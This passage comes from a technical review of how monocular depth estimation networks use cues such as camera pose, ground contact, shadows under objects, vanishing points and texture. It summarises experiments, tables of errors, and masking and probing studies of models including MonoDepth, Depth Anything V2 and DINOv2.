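Random cropping is the usual way to add variety, but it teaches networks the wrong geometry. Depth in these datasets is measured along the direction the camera points, so a point's depth changes when the camera turns in place. For example, if a level camera is 1.5 m above the floor, a spot on the floor 30 degrees below the horizontal has a depth of 2.60 m. If the camera tilts down by 20 degrees, the depth of the same spot increases to 2.95 m.

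A crop from the lower part of the level photograph looks much like a photograph from the tilted camera, with the horizon near or above its upper edge, yet it keeps the original depth of 2.60 m. The crop is really a picture from a level camera whose optical centre is away from the middle of the image, but the network isn't given this information. Cropping does not cause this problem if the method accounts for the optical centre. Koledić and colleagues also crop their training images at random, but their formula for converting the network's output to metres includes the position of the optical centre.

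Zhao and colleagues instead turn the camera mathematically and recompute the depth:

1. Choose a small random rotation T, of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in pitch, roll and yaw.
2. Use the depth z of each pixel q to find the point in space that it shows, P = zK⁻¹q, where q is written as (column, row, 1) and the matrix K holds the focal length and optical centre.
3. Rotate the point to get P′ = TP.
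4. Project P′ back into the image with K to find the pixel's new place, and store the third coordinate of P′ as its new depth.
5. Fill the empty borders of the new picture with mirrored image content, and leave those borders out of the training error.

This works only for rotations, because moving the camera would expose surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. The method therefore adds no new camera heights. Larger rotations worked better than small ones, up to about 40 degrees. At 80 degrees the results got worse, presumably because empty borders took up too much of the picture.

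### Giving the network the pose

The second remedy supplies the camera's height, pitch and roll as an input. Zhao and colleagues convert these three numbers into a picture. They imagine the camera between an endless floor and an endless ceiling 3 m apart, follow the line of sight through each pixel until it hits one of them, and record the depth of that point. Depth is infinite at the horizon, so they apply the inverse tangent, which turns every depth into a number no greater than π/2. They add the resulting picture to the red, green and blue channels as a fourth channel.

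For a level camera, the part of this map below the horizon contains the result of the position formula for every pixel, computed in advance. The network therefore no longer has to find the horizon and only has to estimate how the real scene differs from an empty room.

The table gives the absolute relative errors of networks trained on the natural subsets. "Estimated pose" means a second network estimated height, pitch and roll from the same image at test time.

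| Training method | InteriorNet, natural | InteriorNet, uniform | ScanNet, natural | ScanNet, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.154 | 0.183 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| Rare poses repeated | 0.192 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.218 |
| Random cropping | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.116 | 0.174 |
| Rotation with recomputed depth | 0.138 | 0.168 | 0.115 | 0.166 |
| Pose as three constant channels | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.173 |
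| Pose map, true pose | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Pose map, estimated pose | 0.142 | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.169 |
| Rotation and pose map, true pose | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.143 |
| Rotation and pose map, estimated pose | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.159 |

With the true pose map, the gap between natural and uniform images disappeared on InteriorNet, which supports the view that pose caused it, but most of the gap remained on ScanNet. Using both remedies together also improved two published depth networks of other designs, DORN and VNL. On InteriorNet's natural images, DORN's error fell from 0.128 to 0.085 and VNL's from 0.131 to 0.086.

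The rows for estimated pose are more informative about networks that receive only a photograph. On InteriorNet, the pose map kept only about a quarter of its benefit when the pose was estimated from the image. Most of the gain must therefore have come from information that the pose estimator could not extract, and much of that was probably the camera's height. Height determines the scale of the scene, which a photograph alone does not. Zhao and colleagues found that supplying the true height with a fixed pitch helped more than supplying the true pitch with a fixed height. The gains in the table therefore reflect both better handling of the camera's tilt and more accurate scale.

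A network given the pose map still beat the plain network when the map's height was wrong by up to about 0.3 m or its pitch by up to about 5 degrees. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a network on the pose map alone. Its error was 0.342, compared with 0.414 for predicting the training set's average depth map for every image. The network's predictions were close to the true depth on floors.

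### Poses that never occurred in training

The restricted subsets used to train some networks contained only images from nearly level cameras about 1.5 m above the floor. The natural test images included camera poses outside that range.

| Training method | InteriorNet, restricted | InteriorNet, natural | ScanNet, restricted | ScanNet, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.150 | 0.265 | 0.177 | 0.317 |
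| Pose map | 0.149 | 0.264 | 0.169 | 0.301 |
| Random cropping | 0.139 | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.289 |
| Rotation with recomputed depth | 0.136 | 0.237 | 0.160 | 0.283 |
| Rotation and pose map | 0.131 | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.277 |

The pose map, which had helped most before, now did almost nothing on InteriorNet. This makes sense because the map hardly changed between training images, so the network had no chance to learn what a change in it meant. Rotation added some of the missing variety. But even with both the pose map and rotation, the error remained well above that of a plain network trained on natural poses (0.154 on InteriorNet and 0.125 on ScanNet).

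Random cropping did better here than its faulty geometry would suggest, and on InteriorNet's natural images it had a lower absolute relative error than rotation. Rotation did better on the other measures Zhao and colleagues report, such as the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (65.2% against 63.7%). A network trained on so little variety may benefit from seeing objects in new places, even when the depths are slightly wrong.

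Training with cropping slightly increased error when networks trained on computer-generated images were tested on real ones. For networks trained on InteriorNet and tested on ScanNet's natural images, the error was 0.242 for the plain network, 0.246 with cropping and 0.239 with rotation. Adding a pose map to rotation reduced the error to 0.219 with estimated poses and 0.208 with true ones. Zhao and colleagues write that they trained the pose estimator for this test on ScanNet's natural test set. Unless that is a mistake in the paper, 0.219 understates the error to expect on images the pose estimator was not trained on.

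### Rolled photographs and drone images

Depth foundation models learn from far more varied photographs than KITTI's, but most people hold a camera level. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs from a large general collection and found that most were close to level, with a long tail of tilted ones. They then rotated the test images of five datasets, including KITTI, NYU Depth v2 and ScanNet, by random angles and measured the average absolute relative error after scale-and-shift alignment.

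They tested published models and their own network, which they had trained to reproduce the output of Depth Anything V2. They tried to make this network less sensitive to roll by rotating its training images and by using an estimate of each test image's roll to level it before the network processed it. Their full method combines both steps with extra training tasks.

| Network | No roll | 0–15° | 0–45° | 0–90° |
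|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold, adapted from an image generator | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| Tang and colleagues' plain network | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Trained on rotated images | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Test images levelled first | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Full method | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

A roll of at most 15 degrees raised the error of Depth Anything V2 by 14%. Some of this increase could come from resizing, because a rotated image needs a larger frame and loses detail when it is shrunk to the network's input size. To check this, Tang and colleagues cropped the rotated images to their original size. The errors fell slightly but still grew with the angle.

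When they rotated images in finer steps, the error of their plain network rose up to about 60 degrees and then fell near 90. They attribute the fall to phone photographs stored on their side, which made up a small share of the training images. This pattern is consistent with a network that handles the orientations in its training images, because one that had learned depth independently of orientation should not do better at 90 degrees than at 60.

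The extra tasks involve judgements that don't change when the picture turns, such as which object hides another, which of two objects is really larger, and where a surface bulges or slopes. They were meant to make the network rely more on cues other than vertical position. They accounted for little of the improvement, lowering the error for rolls of up to 90 degrees from 0.110 to 0.106 when rotated training images and levelling were already in place.

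Two other benchmarks found that camera orientation affects accuracy. *Sphere-Depth* (2026) tested networks on panoramas with pitch and roll of up to 40 degrees. Error was generally lowest near the upright pose, though one network's error stayed fairly steady. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) found that camera roll was unexpectedly hard for current models.

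Drones are the extreme case because their cameras can look straight down from any height. For *DAPM*, Ling, Diao and colleagues (2026) rendered 42,000 aerial views from heights of 10 to 100 m, with roll of up to 30 degrees and pitch from slightly above the horizon to past straight down. Their network estimates the camera's pose from the image, computes the depth that empty flat ground would have from that pose, and uses the resulting map to refine its depth estimate. This map is like Zhao and colleagues' pose map but leaves out the ceiling.

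Ling and colleagues' full network, which estimates the camera's pose and uses it to predict depth, had an absolute relative error of 0.252, 8% lower than the 0.274 of a version trained for depth alone. Removing the ground map raised the error to 0.39, but the network without the map still had to estimate the pose as a second task, so the increase may not be due only to losing the pose information.

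## Objects that go undetected: ground contact, dark edges and shadows

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog, which do not appear in the training images, onto a KITTI road. MonoDepth missed both, although it detected a pasted car, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. A network that judges distance from the ground contact point should be able to place unfamiliar objects as easily as a car, since the position formula works for any type of object.

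Missing an object is more dangerous than misjudging its distance, because a vehicle steering by the depth map would have no obstacle to brake for. MonoDepth gave the fridge's pixels the depths of a road, although they showed no road. Those depths must have come from the surrounding image or from the pixels' row in the image.

To represent an obstacle correctly, a network has to find where the obstacle touches the ground and find its outline, so that it can give the whole region the right depth. Van Dijk and de Croon looked for the features that MonoDepth uses for these two tasks, but did not repeat this work on the other three networks. They largely ruled out colour, because recolouring the images barely changed MonoDepth's accuracy.

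### Removing parts of a car

An unfamiliar shape alone did not stop MonoDepth from detecting an object. In their preprint, van Dijk and de Croon describe pasting two triangles into images, one filled with car texture and the other plain black. The network detected both and seemed to use their lowest point to estimate their distance.

They then removed parts of a car to see when it would disappear.

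| Part of the car removed | Result in the depth map |
|---|---|
| None | Whole car |
| Interior | No significant change |
| Everything except the bottom and side edges | Almost the whole car |
| Bottom edge | Two thin objects where the sides were |
| Bottom and side edges | No car |

MonoDepth apparently responds mainly to an object's outline and fills in the rest. The bottom edge also joins the two sides into a single object. Van Dijk and de Croon judged individual images by eye, so their results show which edges can matter but not how often they do.

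### Dark edges and added shadows

The preprint concludes that MonoDepth needs a strong edge where an object meets the ground. In KITTI, the shadow under a car nearly always provides one. The shadow is dark and also contrasts with the road, and the part-removal tests could not show which property mattered.

For the conference paper, van Dijk and de Croon separated the two. They pasted in a shape with a band along its bottom edge and varied the band's brightness from black to white and its thickness up to 15 pixels. They also tried bands with a realistic texture and completely filled shapes. They repeated the test on 60 background images in which the shape did not overlap another car. The shape had no true distance, so they measured error relative to MonoDepth's estimate for a completely filled shape with a realistic texture.

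With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the mean distance error was below 10%. The network did not detect an object with a white edge, even though the edge's contrast with the road was similar. A black edge also produced a smaller error than a realistically textured one. Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the network responds mainly to something dark, rather than to contrast or a recognisable texture.

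Completely filled shapes gave better distance estimates than outlines. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that filling a shape hides background edges that the network could mistake for part of the object's outline. Removing the car's interior made little difference in the one picture discussed earlier, but what is visible through the gap can matter in others.

The 13-pixel threshold is unlikely to apply at every distance. With KITTI's focal length, a 20 cm gap between the road and a car's bumper covers 13 pixels when the car is 11 m away, but only 7 pixels at 20 m. Tyres and dark bumpers may make the edge thicker, or a thinner edge may be enough when an object looks smaller.

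Finally, van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow to the bottom of the fridge and the dog. MonoDepth then detected both. This is the clearest evidence that the shadow matters, because the objects were otherwise unchanged. However, the fridge appeared in the depth map only up to the horizontal edge between its doors, as if that were its top.

### Detecting an object and placing it

These experiments suggest that MonoDepth uses different properties of an object's lower edge to detect the object and to estimate its distance. The edge's darkness, together with the side edges, helps the network detect that something is standing on the road. The edge's height in the image then determines the estimated distance. The fridge without a shadow had a visible lower edge, but MonoDepth could not use its height because it had not detected the fridge. When the camera tilts, the network can detect a car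 but put it at the wrong distance.

The edge experiment only partly separates the two kinds of failure, because it measures both as an error in distance. If the network misses an object 20 m away and fills the gap with flat road, it gives a point on the object 0.7 m above the road a depth of about 35 m, an error of roughly 74%. A mean error just under 10% could therefore mean that the network was slightly wrong in every picture, or that it missed the object in about one picture in eight and was right in the rest. Reporting the number of detections alongside the mean error would distinguish these cases.

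Darkening the lower edge may also make an object easier to detect and its contact point easier to locate.

### Why shadows are reliable in KITTI

The underside of a car is close to the road and blocks light from most of the sky, so the road beneath it is dark even on an overcast day, when the car casts no sharp shadow to one side. Van Dijk and de Croon examined the KITTI images and found a shadow under almost every car. Saunders, Vogiatzis and Manso (2023), in *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, also point out that the dataset contains only dry daytime scenes. A network could therefore learn to detect nearly all the cars in KITTI from the dark band under each car and the car's two sides, without learning much else about cars.

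People use shadows in a similar way, though they still recognise a fridge that has no shadow. *CueClash* (2026), a test of vision-language models, cites 1998 work by Mamassian and colleagues showing that shadows are a strong cue to whether an object is touching a surface.

If MonoDepth depends on a dark lower edge, it should have trouble with ordinary obstacles that lack one, such as a pale concrete block that rests flat on the road with no dark gap beneath it. Low sun could cause a different error by casting a car's shadow towards the camera. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 m tall casts a shadow about 2.6 m long. If the network took the near edge of that shadow for the contact point, it would place a car 20 m away at about 17 m. Van Dijk and de Croon tested neither case.

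### Cars at night

Saunders and colleagues report that vehicles disappear from depth maps of dark scenes, both with their own network, Robust-Depth, and with other leading networks that learn without measured depth. Based on van Dijk and de Croon's results, they believe the cause is the missing shadow under the car.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prepare their network for the dark by training it on KITTI images that a generative model had turned into night scenes. But the generated images kept some of the shadow under the cars, so the network could still use it. They suggest making harsher night images without these shadows.

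Training on altered images reduced the error on real night images. On 500 of them from nuScenes, another driving dataset, Monodepth2 had an absolute relative error of 0.397, compared with 0.355 for the version of Robust-Depth built on the same design. MonoViT, a stronger network, had an error of 0.313, compared with 0.276 for the version of Robust-Depth built on it. These figures are averages over whole images and do not measure how many vehicles the networks missed.

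The shadow explanation is plausible but untested. Night images are also noisier, and a car's body may be nearly as dark as the road around it, so its side edges can disappear along with its shadow. A direct test would darken only the road around a parked car, or brighten only the patch underneath it.

Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, give a reason to insist on such tests. They examined the errors of eight depth networks, mostly in indoor scenes, using a program to label each faulty region with a likely cause, such as a reflective surface or poor lighting. They then edited the images in ways that should have reduced the error if the label was right, for example by brightening poorly lit regions. Only one of the four edits supported its label, and they describe that test as exploratory. They did not test shadows under objects.

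### Objects above the ground

A barrier across a road, or the back of a high lorry, has a lower edge that does not touch the ground. If a network treats this edge as the contact point, it will overestimate the distance. For an object whose lower edge is at height b above the road, the position formula gives

Z′ = ZY/(Y − b),

where Z is the true distance and Y is the camera's height. With KITTI's camera, a bar 10 m away and 1 m above the road would appear to be 25 m away. Missing the bar altogether would have much the same effect, because the road visible just below it is also 25 m away.

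Van Dijk and de Croon's position-only set comes closest to a controlled test. Its cars could be seen as hovering, but all four networks placed them as if they stood on the road.

*Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022), which has the same main title as the later paper by Saunders and colleagues, includes a photograph of a real scene with a horizontal bar across the middle. Many networks trained without measured depth got the bar's depth completely wrong. When the researchers turned the photograph upside down, the bar's estimated depth was right, but the estimates for other things, including people, were wrong.

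The paper offers two possible reasons for the failure. KITTI contains no horizontal bars, and stereo training gives little information about them, because a uniform bar looks much the same when it shifts sideways. Neither reason explains why turning the photograph upside down helped, since the bar was still horizontal and unlike anything in KITTI. The flip changed which edge of the bar was lower and what lay below it, so a rule based on ground contact could be involved, but one photograph isn't enough to tell.

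### Shadows and false obstacles in later networks

A network that treats dark edges as a sign of obstacles might also mistake shadows for obstacles. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) reports that shadows resembling objects, as well as reflections on the ground, occasionally caused such errors in a network based on Monodepth2. The paper gives examples of these errors but does not measure how often they occur.

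Depth foundation models can also produce false obstacles. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and advertisements that create an illusion of depth. They compared the networks' output for each whole photograph with the output for crops centred on the illusion. All six networks they show, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and Marigold, predicted bumps or hollows that did not exist.

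In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full picture, but it predicted obstacles when given only the patch of road with the misleading pattern. Its prediction for the patch therefore depended on the surrounding scene. The illusions combine shading with perspective and other cues, so the study does not show that dark edges alone mislead these networks.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the fridge and dog test on a depth foundation model, or to have removed only the shadow beneath an object. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* found current networks relatively stable under lighting changes, but it varied the light sources for whole scenes.

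Some evidence suggests that newer networks have access to information about shadows. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines DINOv2, the general-purpose image network on which Depth Anything V2 is built. It identifies the internal features that contribute most to depth estimates, then measures how they respond when images are altered to suppress particular cues. One of the three main groups of features responded to shadows and gradual changes in lighting, another to perspective, and the third to abrupt changes in texture. This does not establish that Depth Anything V2 needs a shadow to detect an object, especially since its depth training may have changed how it uses these features.

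Danier and colleagues tested whether probes could match objects with their shadows. They show two examples where the probes failed on all five of their best models, including Depth Anything V2 and DINOv2. In both, the object overlapped the shadow in question, which they suggest may have caused the error. The shadow under a car also touches or overlaps the car in the image, so a probe that can match objects with separate shadows might still fail on the kind of shadow that mattered for MonoDepth.

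## Masking pixels and probing features: where depth information sits

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, used a program to search each image for the pixels that a depth network most needs, then examined what those pixels showed. They did not start from a cue they already suspected, as the experimenters did in the tests with pasted cars and added shadows.

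### Searching for the smallest set of pixels

The method hides as much of an image as it can while keeping the depth map nearly the same. For an image I and a depth network N, it looks for the mask M that minimises

l_dif(N(I), N(I ⊗ M)) + λ · ‖M‖₁/n.

- N(I) is the depth map that the network produces from the whole image.
- M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and I ⊗ M is the image after multiplying each pixel by its number. The images are normalised so that their average value is zero, so a hidden pixel takes on the average colour.
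- l_dif measures how much the two depth maps differ. It adds up differences in depth, in how depth changes from pixel to pixel, and in the direction that surfaces face.
- ‖M‖₁/n is the average of the mask over all n pixels, so it falls as the mask hides more.
- λ sets the price of keeping pixels. With λ = 5, hiding another tenth of the image lowers the total by 0.5, which is worthwhile only if l_dif rises by less than that.

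The target is the network's own depth map rather than the true one, so the mask keeps the pixels needed to reproduce that map, including any errors in it.

Hu and colleagues tried to find M directly, by adjusting its values for one image until the total stopped falling, but the resulting masks were noisy and hard to interpret. They point to the known problem that convolutional networks can respond strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a free search over pixels tends to find these patterns. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail, rely on the same weakness.

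They therefore trained another network, G, to predict the mask from the image, keeping N frozen. G uses one set of weights for about 50,000 training images from NYU Depth v2, so it can't easily exploit the quirks of a single picture. Its masks follow edges and objects. Searching instead for the pixels whose removal most damages the depth prediction gave no useful masks.

In *Improving Depth Gradient Continuity in Transformers*, Yao, Wu and Zhang (2023) later applied the method to a transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of an image can exchange information directly. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, in metres on NYU Depth v2. For these scores, they either kept each pixel or hid it completely.

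| λ | Convolutional network: pixels kept | Error | Transformer: pixels kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.555 | 100% | 0.502 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.568 | 95% | 0.515 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.668 | 70% | 0.553 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.758 | 36% | 0.623 |
| 6 | 22% | 0.882 | 25% | 0.647 |

The lightest mask raised the error by 2%, so Hu and colleagues can fairly describe the accuracy from sparse pixels as similar to the accuracy from whole images. That description is generous for λ = 5, the setting they chose for their analysis, which raised the error by 37%. The transformer's error rose by 24% with the same share of pixels.

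The mask may also add information. G receives the whole image, and if it keeps a chair and hides everything around it, the border of the kept region traces the chair. N could then be using an outline that G supplied.

### Edges, small objects and the vanishing point

The masks on indoor images resembled edge maps, but edge strength did not determine which edges they kept. In one picture the mask dropped a strong edge along the bottom of a cabinet and kept a weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In another it kept the faint line between a bed and the floor. When Hu and colleagues used an ordinary edge map as the mask, the depth estimates were less accurate. They conjecture that the network selects the edges that define the layout of a room.

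Small objects such as chairs tended to stay as filled regions instead of outlines. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these objects and use their sizes to estimate distance. This would contrast with the pasted-car results, where size had no effect and MonoDepth hardly needed the car's interior, but those results came from other networks and street scenes. Alternatively, the mask may be too coarse to trace the outlines of small objects, because G's encoder shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height, so a small object covers only a few cells. Hu and colleagues also suspect that the pressure to hide pixels plays a part.

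In one KITTI image the mask kept a guard rail and dropped a white line painted on the road, although both have strong edges. In every KITTI image it kept the area around the vanishing point, where the sides of the road appear to meet.

On a straight, level road the vanishing point lies on the horizon, so this area would help a network that estimates the horizon level. The result fits the tilted-camera tests, in which the road in the depth maps partly followed the true horizon. The missing white line fits less well, because lane markings also point to the horizon, though the guard rail may have supplied the same information.

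Another explanation, from Hu and colleagues, is that the area matters because it is far away. An error of 10% is 6 m at a distance of 60 m but 0.6 m at 6 m. The logarithm in their error measure reduces this difference, but the distant error still adds about three times as much to the total. Hiding the far end of the road therefore adds a lot to the total error even if the network uses those pixels only to estimate their own depth. As Hu and colleagues note, both explanations can be true, since a network trained to get distant points right might learn to use the vanishing point.

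Covering only the vanishing point and measuring the estimated depth of the nearby road could show whether the network needs that area to find the horizon or only to estimate the area's own depth. The road's estimated depth should change in the first case but not in the second. With KITTI's camera, placing the horizon 10 pixels too low would change the estimate for a stretch of road from 10 m to about 11 m.

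The mask alone doesn't show which cue the network takes from the pixels it identifies. It also doesn't show which parts of the depth map those pixels affect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) objects to highlighting pixels for this second reason, since a depth network makes a separate prediction for every pixel. A highlighted guard rail, for example, might help the network estimate the depth of the road, nearby cars, or only the rail itself.

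### Six cue tasks for twenty models

Probes can test for something more specific than a set of pixels. The six tasks that Danier and colleagues set in *DepthCues* are:

- Elevation, their name for vertical position: estimate the horizon line in photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees.
- Light and shadow: decide whether a given shadow belongs to a given object.
- Occlusion: decide whether something hides part of an object.
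- Perspective: locate the main vanishing point of an outdoor scene.
- Size: decide which of two objects has the larger volume in reality.
- Texture gradient: decide which of two patches on a computer-generated textured surface is closer. Random flips stop the lower patch from always being the closer one.

Two of these tasks test for quantities in the distance formulas, one for the horizon level and the other, indirectly through volume, for the object's true height. A good score doesn't mean that the network combines the horizon level with a contact point or the true height with an apparent size.

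To build a probe, Danier and colleagues pass an image through a frozen model and save one layer's features, a list of numbers for each patch of the image. For tasks that compare two regions, they average the features inside each region, subtract one average from the other, and train a two-layer network to answer from the difference. The horizon and vanishing-point tasks concern the whole image, so the probe for these tasks learns how much weight to give each patch. The researchers try four layers of each model, keep the one that does best on validation images, and train its probe five times.

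The 20 models include image classifiers, models trained on images without labels, image generators and depth networks. The table shows seven of them, with the percentage of correct answers on each task. The last column gives the share of pixels in NYU Depth v2 whose depth a linear probe estimates to within a factor of 1.25.

| Model and training | Elevation | Shadow | Occlusion | Perspective | Size | Texture | Depth |
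|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, depth | 83.7 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2, unlabelled images | 79.1 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| DUSt3R, 3D reconstruction from several views | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, image generation | 69.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 93.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| MiDaS, depth | 71.0 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
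| CroCo, completing one view from another | 56.6 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 92.4 | 68.0 |
| CLIP, matching images to captions | 27.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 44.2 |

Training on depth was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. DINOv2 came second overall without it, and several models with no depth training outscored MiDaS, which was trained on depth. The models trained on several views of a scene did especially well on texture gradient. Danier and colleagues suggest that training on different views of the same surface teaches a model to attend to its fine detail.

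The scores in different columns aren't comparable. Guessing gives about 50% on the four yes-or-no tasks, while the scores for elevation and perspective depend on how much error the benchmark allows. A horizon line counts as correct if it is never more than 10% of the image height from the true one. KITTI images are about 375 pixels tall, so the line can be off by 37 pixels, which is more than the gap between the horizon and the wheels of a car 40 m away. A model could pass this test and still not locate the horizon accurately enough for the position formula.

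Probe scores also differed between versions of Depth Anything V2. The relative-depth version scored 83.7% on elevation, compared with 75.0% for the version later trained to output metres outdoors. The size scores barely differed. Training on images with little variation in camera pose could make horizon information less useful, but Danier and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### Do better cue scores mean better depth?

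Models that scored well on the cue tasks also tended to estimate depth well. Across the 20 models, scores on all six tasks had a moderate to high correlation with depth accuracy but a low correlation with image classification accuracy, so general model quality is unlikely to fully explain the link.

But no single cue score determines depth accuracy. The image classifiers ConvNeXt and ViT reached almost the same depth accuracy, 70.3% and 70.7%, although ConvNeXt scored 55.1% on perspective and ViT 87.6%. CroCo had the highest texture score but only middling depth accuracy. The correlation also compares one set of probes with another. Depth accuracy here measures what a new linear probe can extract from the features, not the accuracy of the depth maps that Depth Anything V2 and MiDaS normally output.

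Danier and colleagues also trained DINOv2 and CLIP on the cue tasks, adjusting only a small number of added weights, and then measured depth again. DINOv2's score rose by 9.4 percentage points on texture, 2.5 on size, 2.4 on elevation and 0.8 on occlusion, but fell by 0.6 on shadow and 2.0 on perspective.

| Features given to the depth probe | DINOv2, accuracy on NYU Depth v2 | CLIP, accuracy on NYU Depth v2 |
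|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.8% | 43.8% |
| After training on the cues | 87.1% | 43.6% |
| Original plus random noise | 87.6% | 43.4% |
| Original plus cue-trained | 88.5% | 44.3% |

The cue-trained features were slightly less accurate than the original features, but joining the two improved slightly on the originals. The small gain held when Danier and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds. On another dataset, where the task is only to judge which of two points is closer, the joined features reduced CLIP's disagreement with human labels from 35.3% to 33.5%.

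The noise condition shows that the gain doesn't come from the larger number of inputs. It could still come from joining any two differently trained copies of a model. A copy trained on an unrelated task would be a better control for that. The gain is also small compared with the 9.4-point improvement on texture. Either texture gradient contributes little to depth in indoor photographs, or DINOv2's original features already contained what the depth probe could use.

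### Depth concepts inside DINOv2

Danier and colleagues chose their six cues in advance. *Into the Rabbit Hull* instead breaks DINOv2's features into recurring components, called concepts, and examines which matter for depth. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each patch's features from a few concepts in a large dictionary. The autoencoder learned 32,000 concepts from 1.4 million photographs. Using about eight per patch, it reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the features.

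To rank the concepts, the researchers trained a linear probe to estimate depth from DINOv2's features. A concept counts as important if it is often strongly active and if it pushes the probe's estimate up or down. They then altered images in five ways and recorded how the activity of the 100 most important concepts changed:

- a local median filter, meant to suppress shadows
- a blur over the whole image, to remove fine detail
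- a high-pass filter, which keeps sharp changes and emphasises the lines of the scene
- a soft edge filter that preserves contours
- a geometric warp, to distort perspective

Of the three main families, the perspective family, whose most typical images contained converging lines, responded to warping and high-pass filtering. The shadow family responded mainly to the median filter, and the texture family responded to both blurring and the median filter. Many concepts responded to a mixture of these changes and did not clearly belong to one family.

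The perspective family has the clearest support, because warping changes a scene's geometry but leaves most of its texture and lighting intact. The shadow label has weaker support, because a median filter removes fine detail as well as small shadows, and the texture family also responded to it. The distinction between the two families therefore depends partly on how the researchers interpreted example images.

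The three families don't include vertical position, but none of the five changes was designed to test it by moving an object up or down against its background. Three concepts elsewhere in the dictionary were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch lay towards the left, right or bottom of the image. A depth network built on DINOv2 therefore always has access to information about vertical position.

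### Present in the features, absent from the output

Image position can produce a respectable depth score even in an untrained network. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes to predict depth from the features of a transformer that had learned only to classify images. On NYU Depth v2, the best probe had an average error of 0.88 m. Probes on the same network with random weights had an error of about 1.1 m, which Sanghavi reports was clearly better than always guessing the average depth. This is probably because a transformer receives each patch's position along with its content, and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows closer surfaces than the top.

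Sanghavi also removed from the features the one direction that each probe used. This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions usually had little effect. Because this is the probe's error and not the network's, the experiment doesn't show that the network uses depth to classify images, as Sanghavi acknowledges.

In brains and language models, too, information can be decodable without being closely tied to behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and measures how much the model's behaviour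 changes. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the size of that change.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe can find information that a network does not use and miss information that it does. They studied a vision transformer trained to count black shapes, copying the features of a patch from one image into the network while it processed another and checking whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing shapes, yet copying those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying a single shape's features from an image of two shapes into an image of one changed the answer from one to two.

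Counting shapes is a much simpler task than estimating depth, but the same procedure would work for depth networks. One could photograph a road with the camera at two different pitches, copy the features that encode the horizon's height from the network's processing of one photograph into its processing of the other, and measure whether the road moves in the depth map. Neither Danier and colleagues nor *Into the Rabbit Hull* altered a depth network's features in this way, so their results don't show whether the depth output uses the horizon information found in Depth Anything V2 or the perspective concepts found in DINOv2. The mismatch that Zou and Marttinen found in a vision-language model is a reason to run this test before assuming that it does.

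## Repainted and redrawn images: texture against shape

Most of the masks and probes dealt with outlines, horizons and vanishing points. Other experiments change the surfaces between the outlines by recolouring a street image, turning it into a pencil sketch or repainting it in the style of another picture.

Researchers in this area use "texture" to mean two things. One is the texture gradient, the pictorial cue in which distant paving stones look finer than near ones. The other is surface appearance, such as the mottled grey of tarmac or the leafy pattern of a hedge. Surface appearance gives little information about distance, but it can help a network tell which region is road and where a car ends.

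The texture gradient is probably of little use in KITTI, as van Dijk and de Croon expected. Many networks process these images at 640 by 192 pixels. At that resolution, a 1 cm stone in the tarmac covers about 0.6 pixels at a distance of 6 m, which is about where the nearest visible road lies. Brick walls and paving have coarser patterns, so some of the gradient remains.

Most edits change both kinds of texture at once.

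| Edit | Texture gradient | Surface appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale or false colours | Kept | Colour changed, brightness pattern kept |
| Flat colours | Removed | Removed |
| Watercolour | Weakened | Fine detail smoothed, colours kept |
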